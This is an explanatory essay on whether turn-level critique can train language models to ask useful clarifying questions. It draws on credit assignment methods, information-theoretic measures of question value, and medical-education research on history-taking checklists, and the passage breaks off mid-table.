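# Can turn-level critique teach language models to ask the right questions?

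## How conversations are turned into training feedback

Requests to a language model often leave out information it needs, so it has to either guess or ask. Developers who want it to ask have to reward good questions during training, which is difficult because a question's benefit appears only later in the conversation, after the model has used the answer. One possible remedy is turn-level critique, which means training the model with feedback on individual messages.

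For example, a model might play the doctor in a written consultation with a 58-year-old man who has had a dry cough for two months. The model asks whether he takes any regular medicines, and he mentions a blood-pressure tablet that he started in the spring. It asks about fever, weight loss and smoking, and he answers no to all of them. Then it asks for the name of the tablet, and he says it is ramipril. Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug well known to cause dry cough, and the model diagnoses this as the cause. Read on their own, the first question and its answer seem routine.

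The developer of this model knows that the diagnosis was right, but not which messages led to it. Training makes some messages more likely and others less likely, so it requires some estimate of how much each part of the conversation contributed to the result. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) collects 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, all from January 2024 to July 2026.

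### Turns, trajectories and simulated users

A turn is one message from the model and the reply it receives. The consultation above has three turns and then a final answer. The whole conversation, from the first message to the final answer, is a trajectory. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next message. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the conversation so far, and training shifts those probabilities.

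Training takes more conversations than real patients or customers could reasonably supply, so developers often use a simulated user, a language model or program that plays the other side. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) uses the game of Twenty Questions. One model asks yes-or-no questions, a second model answers them, and the first wins only if it names the secret word within twenty turns. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical exercise, in which the model has to write a Python function from a vague description. A simulated colleague has the reference code, which the model cannot see, and gives brief answers to clarifying questions (questions that seek information needed to answer well). After at most ten rounds, the model submits its function and receives a score of 1 or 0 based on ten hidden tests.

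That final 1 or 0 is an outcome reward, a single score given at the end of a conversation for its result. Medical systems use similar training methods. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) describes an earlier system, DoctorAgent-RL, that learned to question patients in conversations of two to ten turns. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), a simulated patient answers the doctor model, and an evaluator assesses both how the model conducts the consultation and whether its final diagnosis is correct.

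### From preferences to final scores

The best-known way to train a model on human judgements uses scores for individual responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for the language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts. The whole procedure is a form of preference training.

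A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Developers can apply it to the separate steps of a longer task. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call credit assignment under this approach "inherently myopic", because comparing two texts at one step does not link a later success or failure to an earlier decision.

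With an outcome reward, nobody has to judge the individual messages. The conversation runs to its end, and the result counts. The standard way of turning such results into training updates is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives a score r. The algorithm then computes an advantage A for each attempt:

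A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the scores in the group. The advantage measures how much better an attempt did than the attempts it is compared with, and it scales the training update. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce the attempt's text in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Older algorithms train an extra model to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO doesn't need one because it compares each attempt with the others in its group.

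Suppose the model conducts the cough consultation four times with the same simulated patient. Only the first and fourth conversations end in the right diagnosis, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A successful conversation therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a failed one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If all four conversations had ended the same way, every score would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

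The algorithm applies each value to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in that conversation. The model sees the patient's replies as context but isn't trained on them. In the first conversation, the question about medicines gets +1, and so do the question about fever and any polite filler. If the model also asked about medicines in the second conversation but ignored the reply, the same question gets −1 there. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that every token of an attempt receives the same number when the only reward comes at the end. The theorem covers a slightly simpler version of the formula, without the division. The method can distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but not the good parts of an attempt from the rest. *AgentOPSD* (November 2026) still treated this uniform advantage as the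 standard to improve on.

GRPO can be finer-grained than this. *DeepSeekMath* already included a variant in which a model scores each step of a solution. The algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of 0.5, −1 and 1.5, the tokens in the first step get 1.0, those in the second get 0.5 and those in the third get 1.5. The second step has a positive advantage despite its low score because a good step followed it. Auzina and colleagues instead give every turn its own reward and compare it with the rewards for the same-numbered turn in the group's other conversations, so the third question in one game is compared with the third questions in the others.

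Both variants need something that the plain outcome reward does not supply, namely a judgement of each step or turn.

### Critique of single turns

A turn-level critique is a judgement of a single turn that developers use for training. The critic may be a person, another language model, or a function trained to produce scores. The judgement can be a written comment, a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a score on a scale.

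The form of feedback matters because scores, labels and comments enter training differently. A score can go straight into the reward or the advantage. A label can too once it is converted to a number, or it can be used to select which messages the model should imitate. A comment takes more work to use, since an update needs either a number or a text to imitate. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with comments. An expert model labels every turn of a weaker model's conversations as right or wrong. For each wrong turn, it also writes an explanation of the mistake and a corrected message. The training example for a wrong turn keeps the mistaken message and adds a fixed remark that it was incorrect, and the weaker model learns to produce the explanation followed by the correction. For a right turn, the weaker model learns to repeat what it wrote, with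 a tenth of the weight. After training, the model works without the comments or a critic.

Another route is self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the model written feedback on its attempt, such as an error message or a judge's evaluation. The feedback changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, and training moves the model towards those probabilities when it doesn't see the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model's first attempt on the improved second attempt it makes after a critique. Both methods turn a comment into guidance on individual words, which is much more detailed than one number per conversation.

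This kind of critique has two precursors, neither of which involved asking questions. One is the critique model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, to help people judge texts that are hard to check. Labellers who could read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. The same models could rewrite a summary in response to a critique and give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had any flaw. These yes-or-no labels can also serve as scores, which Saunders and colleagues calculated by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A model that gives 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" thus produces a score of 0.75.

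The other ancestor is process supervision, or feedback on each step of reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a model's solution to a school mathematics problem. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. Training on human step-by-step solutions and training on final answers alone led to similar rates of wrong answers, but sound reasoning required step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and collected about 800,000 labels marking steps as positive, negative or neutral. A step was positive only if it was correct and made progress towards the solution. Reward models trained on these labels were better at picking out correct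 solutions than those trained on final answers.

The method has to be adapted for conversations, because the question about regular medicines is not right or wrong on its own, as a line of algebra is. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, make the general point that actions in interactive tasks have no "clear-cut correctness". Their example is a web agent that wants to post a comment but first has to leave the page to log in. Leaving takes the agent further from the comment box, but it cannot post otherwise. They propose judging an action by how likely the agent is to succeed after it and by how much progress it makes.

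### What the judge has seen

If a question has no correctness of its own, the value of a critique depends heavily on what the critic had in view when giving it. A judge may have read the conversation only as far as the question, or also the reply to it, or everything up to the final answer. Independently of that, the judge may or may not know the right answer. For the question about regular medicines, the six combinations look like this:

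| The judge has read | Without the right diagnosis, the judge can assess | With the right diagnosis, the judge can assess |
|---|---|---|
| the conversation up to the question | whether the question is clear and sensible for a cough | whether it aims at the true cause |
| also the reply | whether the reply adds anything new | whether the reply points towards the true cause |
| the whole conversation | whether the model used the reply later on | whether the question helped to reach the right diagnosis |

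Each row corresponds to existing research. In Zeng and colleagues' formal description, the expert's verdict depends on the conversation so far, the message itself and information about the task, but not on the reply. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) assigns credit using the user's next message, which may supply a fact, reject a proposal or correct a misunderstanding. Methods based on information gain, which is how much a reply reduces uncertainty, also judge a message after the reply. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues wait until the conversation is over, then have a model read all of it and write a short comment on each turn.

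Judges also differ in how much they know about the right answer. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a complete reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers only the final answer, because they feared a full solution would bias the labellers towards one path. In a medical consultation, a judge may likewise know the diagnosis without having a list of the questions a good doctor would have asked. Zeng and colleagues can give their expert both reference actions and the criteria for success.

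*What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) warns that when teacher models see later events or successful solutions, the student may learn to imitate choices that depend on information it does not have when it must act. A judge with such knowledge poses a similar risk. If the judge knows that ramipril caused the cough, it might praise a doctor who asks about ramipril in the first message, although nothing in the patient's complaint had singled out that drug.

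A learned critic combines features of more than one row. The critic of Xi and colleagues reads the conversation only up to the current action, but its training targets come from the outcomes of complete attempts, so its score estimates eventual success. Zhou and colleagues also let their critic read the reference solution, which stays hidden from the policy. A critic of this kind could give the question about medicines a high score before the patient has replied, if its training conversations included enough cases in which a similar question had led to the diagnosis.

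## What makes a question worth asking

A critic that scores questions needs a standard for comparing them. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace two such standards to statistics and decision theory. The first, from the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments, is how much an observation reduces uncertainty. The second is how much the observation improves the decision that follows, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1966 as the value of information.

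### Belief and information gain

An asker starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each possible answer. Entropy measures how uncertain that belief is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is summed over the possible answers and measured in bits. If one answer is certain, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. Information gain is the entropy before a reply minus the entropy after it.

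Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely illnesses and answers every question truthfully with yes or no. A question that separates four of the illnesses from the other four leaves four candidates whatever the reply. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, so the gain is 1 bit. The doctor could instead guess and ask about a single illness. A yes settles the matter and gains 3 bits. A no leaves seven candidates and an entropy of 2.81 bits, so it gains only about 0.19. The guess is right one time in eight, and its average gain is

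1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 ≈ 0.54 bits

This average is the expected gain, which the doctor can work out before asking. The realised gain is what the actual reply brings, either 3 bits or 0.19 bits. For the halving question, the expected and realised gains are the same. A doctor who keeps halving always needs three questions, while one who guesses illness by illness needs about 4.4 on average. Yet a critic who scored by realised gain would rate a lucky guess three times as highly as the halving question.

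### Information that changes a decision

A question that reduces uncertainty is not always worth asking. Suppose that seven of the eight illnesses need only rest and the eighth needs an antibiotic. The halving question still gives 1 bit of information about the illness, but it can't change the treatment. If the answer rules out the eighth illness, the doctor recommends rest. If not, the eighth is one of four candidates, and rest is still right three times out of four.

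The value of information captures this. Let V be the expected result of the best decision available under a given belief. The value of a question is then

E[V(belief after the reply)] − V(belief now)

where E stands for the average over possible replies. If the right treatment counts as 1 and the wrong one as 0, V starts at 7/8. After the halving question it is 1 half the time and 3/4 half the time, which averages 7/8 again, so the question is worth nothing if the doctor must treat the patient straight after it. Asking directly about the eighth illness gains only 0.54 bits but raises V to 1.

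A question's usefulness also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving the eighth illness untreated were ten times as bad as giving a needless antibiotic, the doctor would prescribe the antibiotic to everyone by default. The halving question would then be useful because it would identify the half of the patients who could safely go without it.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) describes the same problem for any number n of possibilities. Each test checks one possibility, and only the last possibility requires a different decision. A method designed only to rule out as many possibilities as it can ranks all the tests equally, so it may run about n/2 of them on average, when testing the last possibility would have been enough.

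The two standards are related. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, shows that information gain is the value of information for someone who must state probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer. A developer who measures questions in bits has therefore chosen a goal, which is to state accurate probabilities, even if the real task is to pick a treatment.

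### Replies that increase uncertainty

Realised gain can be negative, although expected gain never is. Suppose 200 men have a dry cough. An ACE inhibitor is the cause in 20 of them. The other 180 have some other cause, which for simplicity counts as a single alternative. Ten of these 180 also take an ACE inhibitor. Before asking about medicines, the doctor gives the drug a 10% probability of being the cause, so the entropy is 0.47 bits.

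For the 170 men who don't take the drug, the answer removes all doubt about the cause. Among the 30 who do, the drug is the cause in 20, so its probability rises to 67% and the entropy rises to 0.92 bits. For these 30, the answer makes an unlikely diagnosis the leading one but leaves the doctor less certain than before.

DeGroot argues that such a reply does not contain negative information, since it shows that the earlier belief was misleading. He proposes using the new belief to compare the best decision after the reply with the decision the asker would have made without it. The result can't be negative, because the old decision can't be better than the new one by that belief. When the task is to state probabilities, his measure becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_new log₂(p_new / p_old). When the task is to name the most likely cause, it is the improvement in accuracy from changing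 the diagnosis.

| Reply | Number of men | Fall in entropy (bits) | DeGroot's measure (bits) | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ACE inhibitor | 170 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Takes an ACE inhibitor | 30 | −0.45 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Average | 200 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Measured in bits, the two versions give the question the same average value but very different values in each conversation. A critic who used the fall in entropy would penalise the question about medicines in exactly the consultations where it moved the doctor towards the right answer, whereas a critic who used DeGroot's measure would score it highest there.

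### Two findings that matter only together

An asker who always picks the best single question is myopic, meaning they consider only the immediate effect of each turn. They can choose very poorly when two replies are useful only together.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and the doctor may ask two of three questions. The first asks about finding X and the second about finding Y, each of which is present in half of all patients. Patients with disease A have both findings or neither, while patients with disease B have exactly one. The answer to the third question, C, indicates the right disease 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of X and Y.

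There are four equally likely combinations of findings, two for each disease. If the patient has X, either he also has Y and the disease is A, or he lacks Y and it is B. Both are still equally likely, so the answer gains 0 bits. The same is true if he doesn't have X, or if the doctor asks about Y first. Question C moves the belief from 50/50 to 70/30, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.88, a gain of about 0.12 bits.

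| First question | Immediate gain | Accuracy if the doctor stops there | Best accuracy after one more question |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |
| Y | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |
| C | 0.12 bits | 70% | 70% |

The myopic doctor asks C first. X or Y alone then reveals nothing, so the belief stays at 70/30 and the consultation ends with 70% accuracy. A doctor who asks X and then Y is always right. Scoring questions by value of information instead of bits still favors C, because C immediately raises accuracy by 20 percentage points and X doesn't raise it at all. The lookahead value in the last column does help. It is the expected final result after asking a question, estimated from the possible continuations.

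This also happens, in milder form, in ordinary consultations. Knowing when a patient started taking a tablet does little to help a doctor judge whether it caused his cough unless she also knows when the cough began.

The case also shows why it is hard to divide credit between turns. DeGroot proves that the expected information from successive observations adds up to the expected information from all of them together. Here X and Y together give 1 bit. Whichever the doctor asks first gives 0 bits, and the other then gives 1. A critic that scored each turn by its own gain would get the total right but give all the credit to the second question.

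Golovin and colleagues built a much larger example, in which eleven questions are enough to identify the right class among 1,024. One question supplies a key, and the other ten supply the digits of the class in a code that only the key unlocks. Neither the key nor the digits help alone, so a myopic asker sees no benefit in asking for either. The only questions that look useful check one class at a time, and working through them takes more than 500 questions on average. The result applies to any rule that judges a question only by how the reply changes the probabilities of the classes, including information gain and the value of information.

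### When the myopic choice is good enough

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation. Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing the best observations is intractable in general, even for some fairly simple probability models, so it helps to know when an asker can do well without planning ahead. The main condition is diminishing returns, which means that learning more never makes a question more useful.

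Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, make this precise for choices that depend on earlier replies. Write Δ(q | r) for the expected increase in some score from asking question q after replies r. The score must satisfy two conditions:

- It is adaptive monotone if Δ(q | r) is never negative, so that no question is expected to do harm.
- It is adaptive submodular if Δ(q | r) ≥ Δ(q | r′) whenever r′ contains all the replies in r and possibly more.

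If both hold, an asker who always picks the question with the largest Δ achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the average score of the best possible plan with the same number of questions. With twice as many questions as the best plan, the guarantee rises to 86%. An asker who always finds a question at least half as good as the best one available is still guaranteed 39% with the same number of questions as the best plan.

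These percentages refer to the score, which may not be diagnostic accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the asker knows the probabilities at least approximately and that asking does not change the hidden facts. A patient who is alarmed by a question and starts hiding things would violate the second assumption.

The two-clue case violates diminishing returns because asking about Y gains 0 bits of information at the start but 1 bit after asking about X. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use the same pair of clues as a counterexample. They also show that information gain does have diminishing returns for sets of questions chosen in advance if the replies are independent of one another once the target is known. X and Y don't meet this condition because, among patients with disease A, knowing one finding determines the other.

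Independence of this kind also helps when the asker picks questions one at a time. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) reports that greedily reducing uncertainty is then near-optimal, even if replies are sometimes wrong. The guarantee in *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015), however, depends on how well the noisy replies separate the possibilities. If they separate them too weakly, the greedy asker can fail to pick informative questions.

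The independence condition can easily fail in medicine. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing a treatment. Test results may be independent given the patient's condition, but one treatment can serve several conditions, so the results are not independent given the treatment. In such cases the greedy asker can do arbitrarily badly.

Even so, a score computed one question at a time can work in the two-clue case. Golovin and colleagues propose scoring a question by how well it separates underlying situations that call for different decisions, and Chen and colleagues extend the idea to unreliable replies. Here there are four situations, one for each combination of X and Y. Pairing each A situation with each B situation gives four pairs, and each pair's weight is the product of its two probabilities, 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Asking about X rules out two situations and with them three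 of the four pairs, for a score of 3/16, or about 0.19. Question C rules out no situations but reduces every pair's weight by 4/7, because its wrong reply is 3/7 as likely as its right one. Its score is therefore 1/4 × 4/7, or about 0.14. The doctor asks about X first, then Y by the same rule, and always reaches the right diagnosis.

A judge of single turns can thus recognise a good question even when it gives no immediate information about the answer. But the judge needs a list of the possible hidden situations and the probability of each reply in each one. A developer can write these down for a game or a small diagnostic table, but could hardly do so for an open conversation.

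It is less clear how much the choice of score matters outside such constructed cases. Golovin and colleagues ran simulations in which an algorithm chose pairs of lotteries to show a person, to find out which of four economic theories explained the person's choices. When answers were noisy, picking tests by their immediate value of information did worse than picking them at random. Information gain did better than random choice, and a fast approximation of the pair-based score did better still. But when the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain was slightly ahead. A myopic rule can therefore be reasonable in practice, although it has no theoretical guarantee when replies depend on each other in certain ways.

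### Order and stopping

Choosing questions one at a time has an advantage over a fixed questionnaire because each choice can depend on earlier replies. Krause and Guestrin call such a strategy a conditional plan. In the cough consultation, asking for the name of the tablet makes sense only after the patient has mentioned one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, build medical tasks from diagnostic pathways in which one finding determines what is relevant next. They report that a wrong order lowers models' accuracy even when all the necessary information eventually arrives.

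The value of a question therefore depends on when it is asked as much as on how it is worded. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026), which uses information gain as a training reward, proves that ignoring this can sharply reduce an asker's chance of success. For any number of turns d, there is a task in which an asker who uses the current belief always succeeds, while one who looks only at the visible state of the task succeeds with a probability of at most 2^(1−d). With five turns, that limit is about 6%.

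The asker also has to decide when to stop, and the right number of questions may depend on the answer. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which the hidden animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills identifies the shark. Identifying the penguin takes three questions, about gills, eggs and feathers, to rule out the other three animals. A model trained to ask exactly three questions would ask two unnecessary ones when the animal is a shark, while a model trained to ask only one would have to guess when it is a penguin.

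Golovin and colleagues let the asker stop without complete certainty, as soon as no further test could change the decision. In the antibiotic example, the doctor can stop after ruling out the eighth illness, even if all seven others remain possible.

Questions also take time, and some medical tests carry risks. Krause and Guestrin subtract a cost for each observation and note that testing can cost more than any possible result is worth. In the two-clue case, let a correct diagnosis be worth 1 and each question cost 0.1. Guessing immediately gives an expected value of 0.5, asking C gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and asking X and Y gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If each question costs 0.3, the three plans give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, so the doctor should guess without asking anything.

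Myopia can distort this decision as well. Suppose C is unavailable and each question again deducts 0.1 from the result. Neither X nor Y alone seems worth the deduction, so a doctor who looks only one question ahead guesses immediately, with an expected result of 0.5. Asking both X and Y would have raised it to 0.8.

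## How doctors' questioning has been studied, scored and taught

Doctors rarely calculate how useful a question is. In *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, Elstein and Schwarz (2002) estimate that probably only a minority of them use Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, in daily practice. But medical schools have to teach students what to ask, and examiners have scored students' questions one by one for more than four decades. Their results, and their arguments about them, bear directly on whether a critic can judge a question by itself.

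### Early hypotheses

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University observed experienced doctors and students interviewing standardised patients (actors or volunteers playing a patient with a particular illness). The Michigan participants thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a recording afterwards and described what they had been thinking. The Michigan group published its findings in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), edited by Arthur Elstein.

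*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reviews both projects. Within a few minutes, participants at every level had several possible diagnoses in mind, and they used later questions to confirm or rule them out. Experts didn't form more hypotheses than novices or form them faster, but their hypotheses were better, and the accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization* (Sprafka, 1973), a thesis from the Michigan project, likewise found that it made little difference whether students formed their first hypothesis early or late.

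Doctors often think of the correct diagnosis before they ask their first question. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care consultations. In 78% of them, the doctor thought of the correct diagnosis from the patient's opening complaint alone, and in another 16% from the history. Most of the time, then, doctors use questions to choose between hypotheses they already have.

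Doctors vary in how many questions they ask. *Comparison of diagnostic methods* (1980) describes an experiment at McMaster in which 20 family physicians and 20 internists saw the same four simulated patients. The two groups considered similar numbers and types of hypotheses, but the family physicians asked significantly fewer questions about the patient's history.

The early studies also found that a doctor's success on one case did little to predict success on the next. Correlations were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, so performance on one case explained at most 9% of the variation on another. Elstein called this content specificity. Elstein and Schwarz attribute it to the doctor's knowledge of the particular disease, since successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both test hypotheses. A general habit of asking good questions therefore explains less of a doctor's success than one might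 expect. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that ACE inhibitors can cause coughs has little reason to ask a coughing patient which tablet they take.

### Questions that test only one hypothesis

A question can fit the doctor's leading hypothesis and still not help the doctor choose between hypotheses. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, gives the example of a patient with pain in one foot, which could come from nerve damage or poor blood supply. Asking about tingling or burning in that foot feels relevant to nerve damage but does little to separate the two. Asking whether the other foot is also painful and numb is better, because nerve damage of this kind usually affects both feet.

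Psychologists call the preference for such uninformative evidence pseudodiagnosticity. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, tested whether feedback could correct it. They asked 167 psychology students to work out which of two islands a pot came from. The pot had a wide mouth and a curved handle, and the students could uncover only two of these four percentages:

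| Share of the island's pots with the feature | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

The useful choice is to uncover the same feature for both islands, and either feature points to Shell. More than three quarters of the students chose some other pair on the first trial. Those who uncovered both Coral figures saw that most of Coral's pots matched theirs and were likely to name Coral wrongly, while those who uncovered both Shell figures were likely to name Shell and be right by luck.

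The students did this for four different pots and learned the right answer after each one. Half of them then also had to uncover a third percentage, which always completed one useful comparison. The next table shows how often students who had just made a useless choice switched to a useful one for the next pot. It pools all trials, so the same student can appear more than once.

| Previous answer | Learned only the right island | Also uncovered a third percentage |
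|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 of 113 (4%) | 10 of 58 (17%) |
| Wrong | 17 of 77 (22%) | 35 of 65 (54%) |

Students who learned only the result, and were right by luck, almost always kept the bad habit. On the last trial, all 41 such students repeated their useless choice. An outcome reward can reinforce pointless questions in the same way. Students changed most often when they had been wrong and could see the comparison they had missed. By the fourth pot, 71% of the group that saw the third percentage chose useful data, compared with 33% of the other group.

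Pots are a long way from patients, but Doherty and colleagues cite earlier work in which advanced medical students made the same error.

A related failure is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. Elstein and Schwarz write that clinicians can quickly commit to one hypothesis and tend to overemphasise positive findings and discount negative ones. *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* studied 75 participants, including 25 third-year medical students and 25 residents (doctors in specialist training). The participants read case descriptions in which inconsistent information appeared midway.

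This design tests whether doctors change their minds when they are given contradictory evidence. In a real consultation, a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may never ask the question that would reveal that evidence. Nendaz and colleagues note that medical teaching has the same limitation, because it mostly uses written cases that already contain the essential findings. To test whether students can ask the right questions, examiners have to give them only the opening complaint and a patient to question.

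### Checklists and global ratings

The usual way to assess doctors' questioning is the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of stations, each with a short task such as interviewing a standardised patient. Examiners often score candidates with a checklist, marking items such as "asks about regular medicines" as done or not done. They can instead give a global rating, judging the whole performance on a scale.

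A checklist is a form of turn-level scoring, since a candidate earns credit for each listed question regardless of the rest of the interview. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known case against checklists. At two psychiatry stations, global ratings rose with candidates' experience, but checklist scores didn't.

The usual explanation follows from the research on early hypotheses. Norman argues that doctors gain little by collecting a lot of data, which makes thoroughness a poor sign of expertise. In the cough consultation, an experienced doctor who suspects the blood-pressure tablet may skip the questions about sleep and appetite. If those questions are on the checklist, she loses marks for being efficient, while a student who asks everything in a memorised order gets those marks.

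Finding something better to count proved hard. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues filmed 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians in two 15-minute interviews each and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said. The rest included summaries, explanations and expressions of empathy. The groups seemed to follow different patterns over time, but only their use of summaries differed significantly. The researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were too subtle to capture by counting and classifying utterances.

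*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* also provides evidence against checklists. It compared several scores for 144 residents. The checklist score correlated weakly with the global rating (0.19) and not significantly with a written knowledge test (0.14). The correlation between the global rating and the knowledge test was also fairly weak (0.27).

Defenders of checklists have replied that the 1999 result does not generalise. In 2019, Wood and Pugh analysed 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores stayed flat at only one station. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is a much broader test than two psychiatry stations, but all the candidates were still in training, so it doesn't settle whether long-practising doctors lose marks for taking shortcuts.

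Much also depends on what is on the list. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, started with six cases and about 20 checklist items for each. Four clinicians then picked out the items that helped to distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers scored 155 final-year students on both the long and the short lists:

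| Measure | Long checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the standardised patients' marking (kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well an average item separates strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency of the scores | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| How well scores generalise | 0.504 | 0.533 |

The short lists did better on every measure, although only slightly on the last. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that items students perform without thinking add noise to the score. These measures show how well the test works, so they don't prove that students who score high on the short lists make better diagnoses. But the results support the idea that a judge can score questions one at a time if it credits only those that could change the diagnosis. The clinicians used their judgement to do roughly what the pair-based score of Golovin and colleagues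 calculates, which was possible because they knew the case and its competing diagnoses in advance.

Examiners can also give some items more weight than others. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) rescored a final-year examination of 13 stations, taken by about 260 students, with and without such weights. A student might get 0 points for leaving out a weighted item, 1 for doing it and 4 for doing it well. Weighting changed the outcome for eight students, or 3%, which Homer and colleagues estimate is about 30% of those near the pass mark. Weighted scores also agreed better with the examiners' global grades.

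Neither selection nor weighting takes account of when a candidate asks a question, so two candidates who ask the same questions can earn the same checklist score even if only one is following a line of reasoning. *Beyond standard checklist assessment* (LaRochelle, Durning et al., 2016) addressed this with a coherence score, which measures how closely a candidate's questions follow a logical order. Coherence correlated with both checklist scores and global ratings, and it explained more of the variation in performance as global ratings improved.

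### Feedback on trainees' questions

Unlike an examination, which only has to rank students, feedback has to improve them. In several recent trials, students practised on patients played by language models, and some received automated comments. The students got better at taking a history in general, but there is little sign that they got better at choosing the questions that decide a diagnosis.

*Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students* (Brügge, Ricchizzi and colleagues, 2024) reports a small randomised trial in Germany. Each student interviewed four simulated patients, with six minutes for each. After every interview, ChatGPT gave the feedback group scores on eight criteria, a short explanation of each score and three suggestions, while the control group took a two-minute break. Two raters who did not know which group each student was in then scored the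 transcripts on the same eight criteria.

The final analysis included 21 students. By the fourth case, the feedback group averaged 3.60 out of 5 and the control group 3.02, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.049). Part of the difference came from a fall in the control group's average, which had been 3.21. The feedback group improved at creating context and securing information, which includes summarising and checking facts with the patient. Its scores for focusing questions did not improve significantly (p = 0.265). The raters used the criteria that the feedback had taught. The trial did not report whether the students' diagnoses became more accurate.

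A larger Swedish study supports the same conclusion. *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* (Borg, Schiött and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 students who received feedback with 54 who did not. The groups alternated by week and hospital site, so the study was not randomised. All the students practised on nine virtual patients with rheumatic diseases and attended seminars with specialists. The feedback group also received about a page of comments after each of the five interviews with a talking robot. Every student then interviewed a standardised patient for eight minutes and was scored by a specialist who did not know which group the student was in.

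| Part of the examination | Maximum points | Result with feedback |
|---|---|---|
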